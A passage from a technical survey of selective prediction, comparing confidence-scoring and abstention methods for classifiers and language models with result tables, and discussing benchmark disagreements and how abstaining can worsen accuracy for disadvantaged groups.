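For language models, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compares trained probes with semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The excess AURC for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, was:

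| Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ (biomedicine) | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.194 | 0.244 | 0.225 |
| Correctness probe | 0.087 | 0.237 | 0.242 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.045 | 0.163 | 0.210 |
| Correctness probe and semantic entropy | 0.055 | 0.184 | 0.236 |

For this model, semantic entropy alone ranked answers best on all three datasets, and adding the probe made the ranking worse. The probe beat token probabilities on TriviaQA but not on the medical questions. Liu and colleagues' detector for Qwen3.5-9B did better against sampling methods, so how useful a probe is depends on the model and the questions.

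### Why method papers and benchmarks disagree

Weak baselines explain part of the disagreement. A softmax score can suffer from rounding, label smoothing or a fault that normalisation would correct, and a new method then gets credit for avoiding a problem that is easy to fix. The baseline classifier can also be poorly trained, as the ImageNet network in the EUAT experiments seems to have been.

Tuning can favour or disadvantage a method. Researchers who propose a method usually know which settings suit it, while a benchmark must divide its computing time among many methods. Pugnana and colleagues gave each search 20 trials and chose the final settings mainly by validation accuracy. Such a search does not help a method that improves only the ranking of answers. Deep Gamblers may have been at a disadvantage on two-class problems, where useful payoffs lie between 1 and 2 and a small error in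 the setting matters more.

Small effects are hard to detect on small test sets. One of Bernhardt and colleagues' datasets has about 156 test images, on which the classifier makes about 40 mistakes. With so few mistakes, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about four percentage points. ConfidNet's gain on CIFAR-10 was about one point or less, and a gain of that size would be too small to confirm or rule out on this dataset.

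The choice of measure affects how large an improvement appears. CANARY lowered excess AURC by 11% on EfficientNet-B4 but AUGRC by only 1.3%, partly because AUGRC includes a term for the classifier's error rate that no ranking can remove. The choice of measure can also change which method ranks first when methods alter the classifier. In Jaeger and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet did better than the softmax score with Monte Carlo dropout on AUROC but worse on AURC.

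The benchmarks by Jaeger, Bernhardt, Pugnana and their colleagues also leave out many of the disputed methods, including AvUC, EUAT, CLUE and the correctness ranking loss. The softmax score's strong results in these studies are therefore good evidence against relying on confidence heads or abstain outputs by default, but little evidence about losses that depend on whether each answer is right.

### Groups that lose when a system abstains

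Average results can also hide harm to some of the people a classifier serves. Suppose a system for chest X-rays has learned to associate fluid around the lungs with the tube that doctors use to drain it. It will confidently miss patients who have fluid but no tube yet. In this invented example, it answers only when its confidence is above a threshold:

| | Patients | Accuracy without abstaining | Patients answered | Accuracy among those answered |
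|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid without a tube | 100 | 60% | 50 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 90% | 740 | 97% |
| All | 1,000 | 87% | 790 | 94% |

Abstaining improves the average but makes the answers worse for the patients who most need a diagnosis.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in real data. It covers five datasets in which classifiers learn a misleading association, including one of chest X-rays where the association involves drainage tubes. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy for the worst group fell as coverage, the share of inputs the classifier answers, decreased. On three other datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some coverages and fell at others.

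On the fifth dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose for every group, but unequally. When the classifier answered only half of the inputs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to the softmax score, so averaging several predictions did not solve the problem.

Jones and colleagues reduced the gaps between groups by training the classifier to perform about equally well on every group before it abstains. Abstaining then improved accuracy for all groups. The method requires group labels during training, which are not always available.

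Pugnana and colleagues found that most methods declined the rarer class disproportionately on seven two-class datasets where that class made up at most a quarter of the examples. At 70% coverage, the rarer class's share of answered inputs was less than half its share of all inputs for 11 of the 18 methods. For SelectiveNet the ratio was 37.5%, so a class with 20% of all inputs would make up only 7.5% of those answered. Two methods that choose their thresholds to protect the ranking of the two classes kept the rarer class's share of answered inputs close to its share of all inputs.

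### The families side by side

The last three rows of the table cover alternatives that work with ordinary cross-entropy training.

| Family | What it adds | Training cost | Effect on the classifier | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence head | A small network that predicts correctness | A second training stage | None if the classifier is frozen | ConfidNet raised AUPR-Error on CIFAR-10 from 48.4 to 53.7 over five runs | Few mistakes to learn from; results vary widely between datasets |
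| Abstain output | An extra class or a selection head | About one ordinary run, but one per coverage for SelectiveNet | Often more accurate | Self-adaptive training was never significantly worse than the leaders on 44 datasets | The softmax score usually ranks answers better than the added output |
| Loss that depends on correctness | A term for ranking, entropy or features | From almost nothing to about 16 times as long per pass | Small changes, often for the better | The ranking loss cut excess AURC by 43% on CIFAR-10 at similar accuracy | Few independent tests, and often weak baselines |
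| Softened loss | Smoothed labels or a focal factor | Almost none | Small changes in either direction | Label smoothing cut ECE on CIFAR-100 from 19.5% to 2.3% | Temperature scaling calibrates at least as well; label smoothing harms the ranking |
| Evidential output | An amount of evidence for each class | About one ordinary run | Usually small changes | A prior network raised AUROC for detecting house numbers from 90.1% to 98.5% | Little or no gain in finding errors; the uncertainty depends on a chosen penalty |
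| Deep ensemble | Several full networks | Five to ten times as much | More accurate | First in error rate at every coverage on 44 datasets | Every prediction costs five to ten times as much |
| Logit normalisation | One tuned number | None | None | Better ranking for 58 of 84 ImageNet classifiers | No gain where the softmax score already ranks well |
| Feature distance (CANARY) | Stored features of the training images | None | None | Matched or beat the softmax score in 382 of 385 tests | Tiny gains on strong networks; no comparison with normalised logits |
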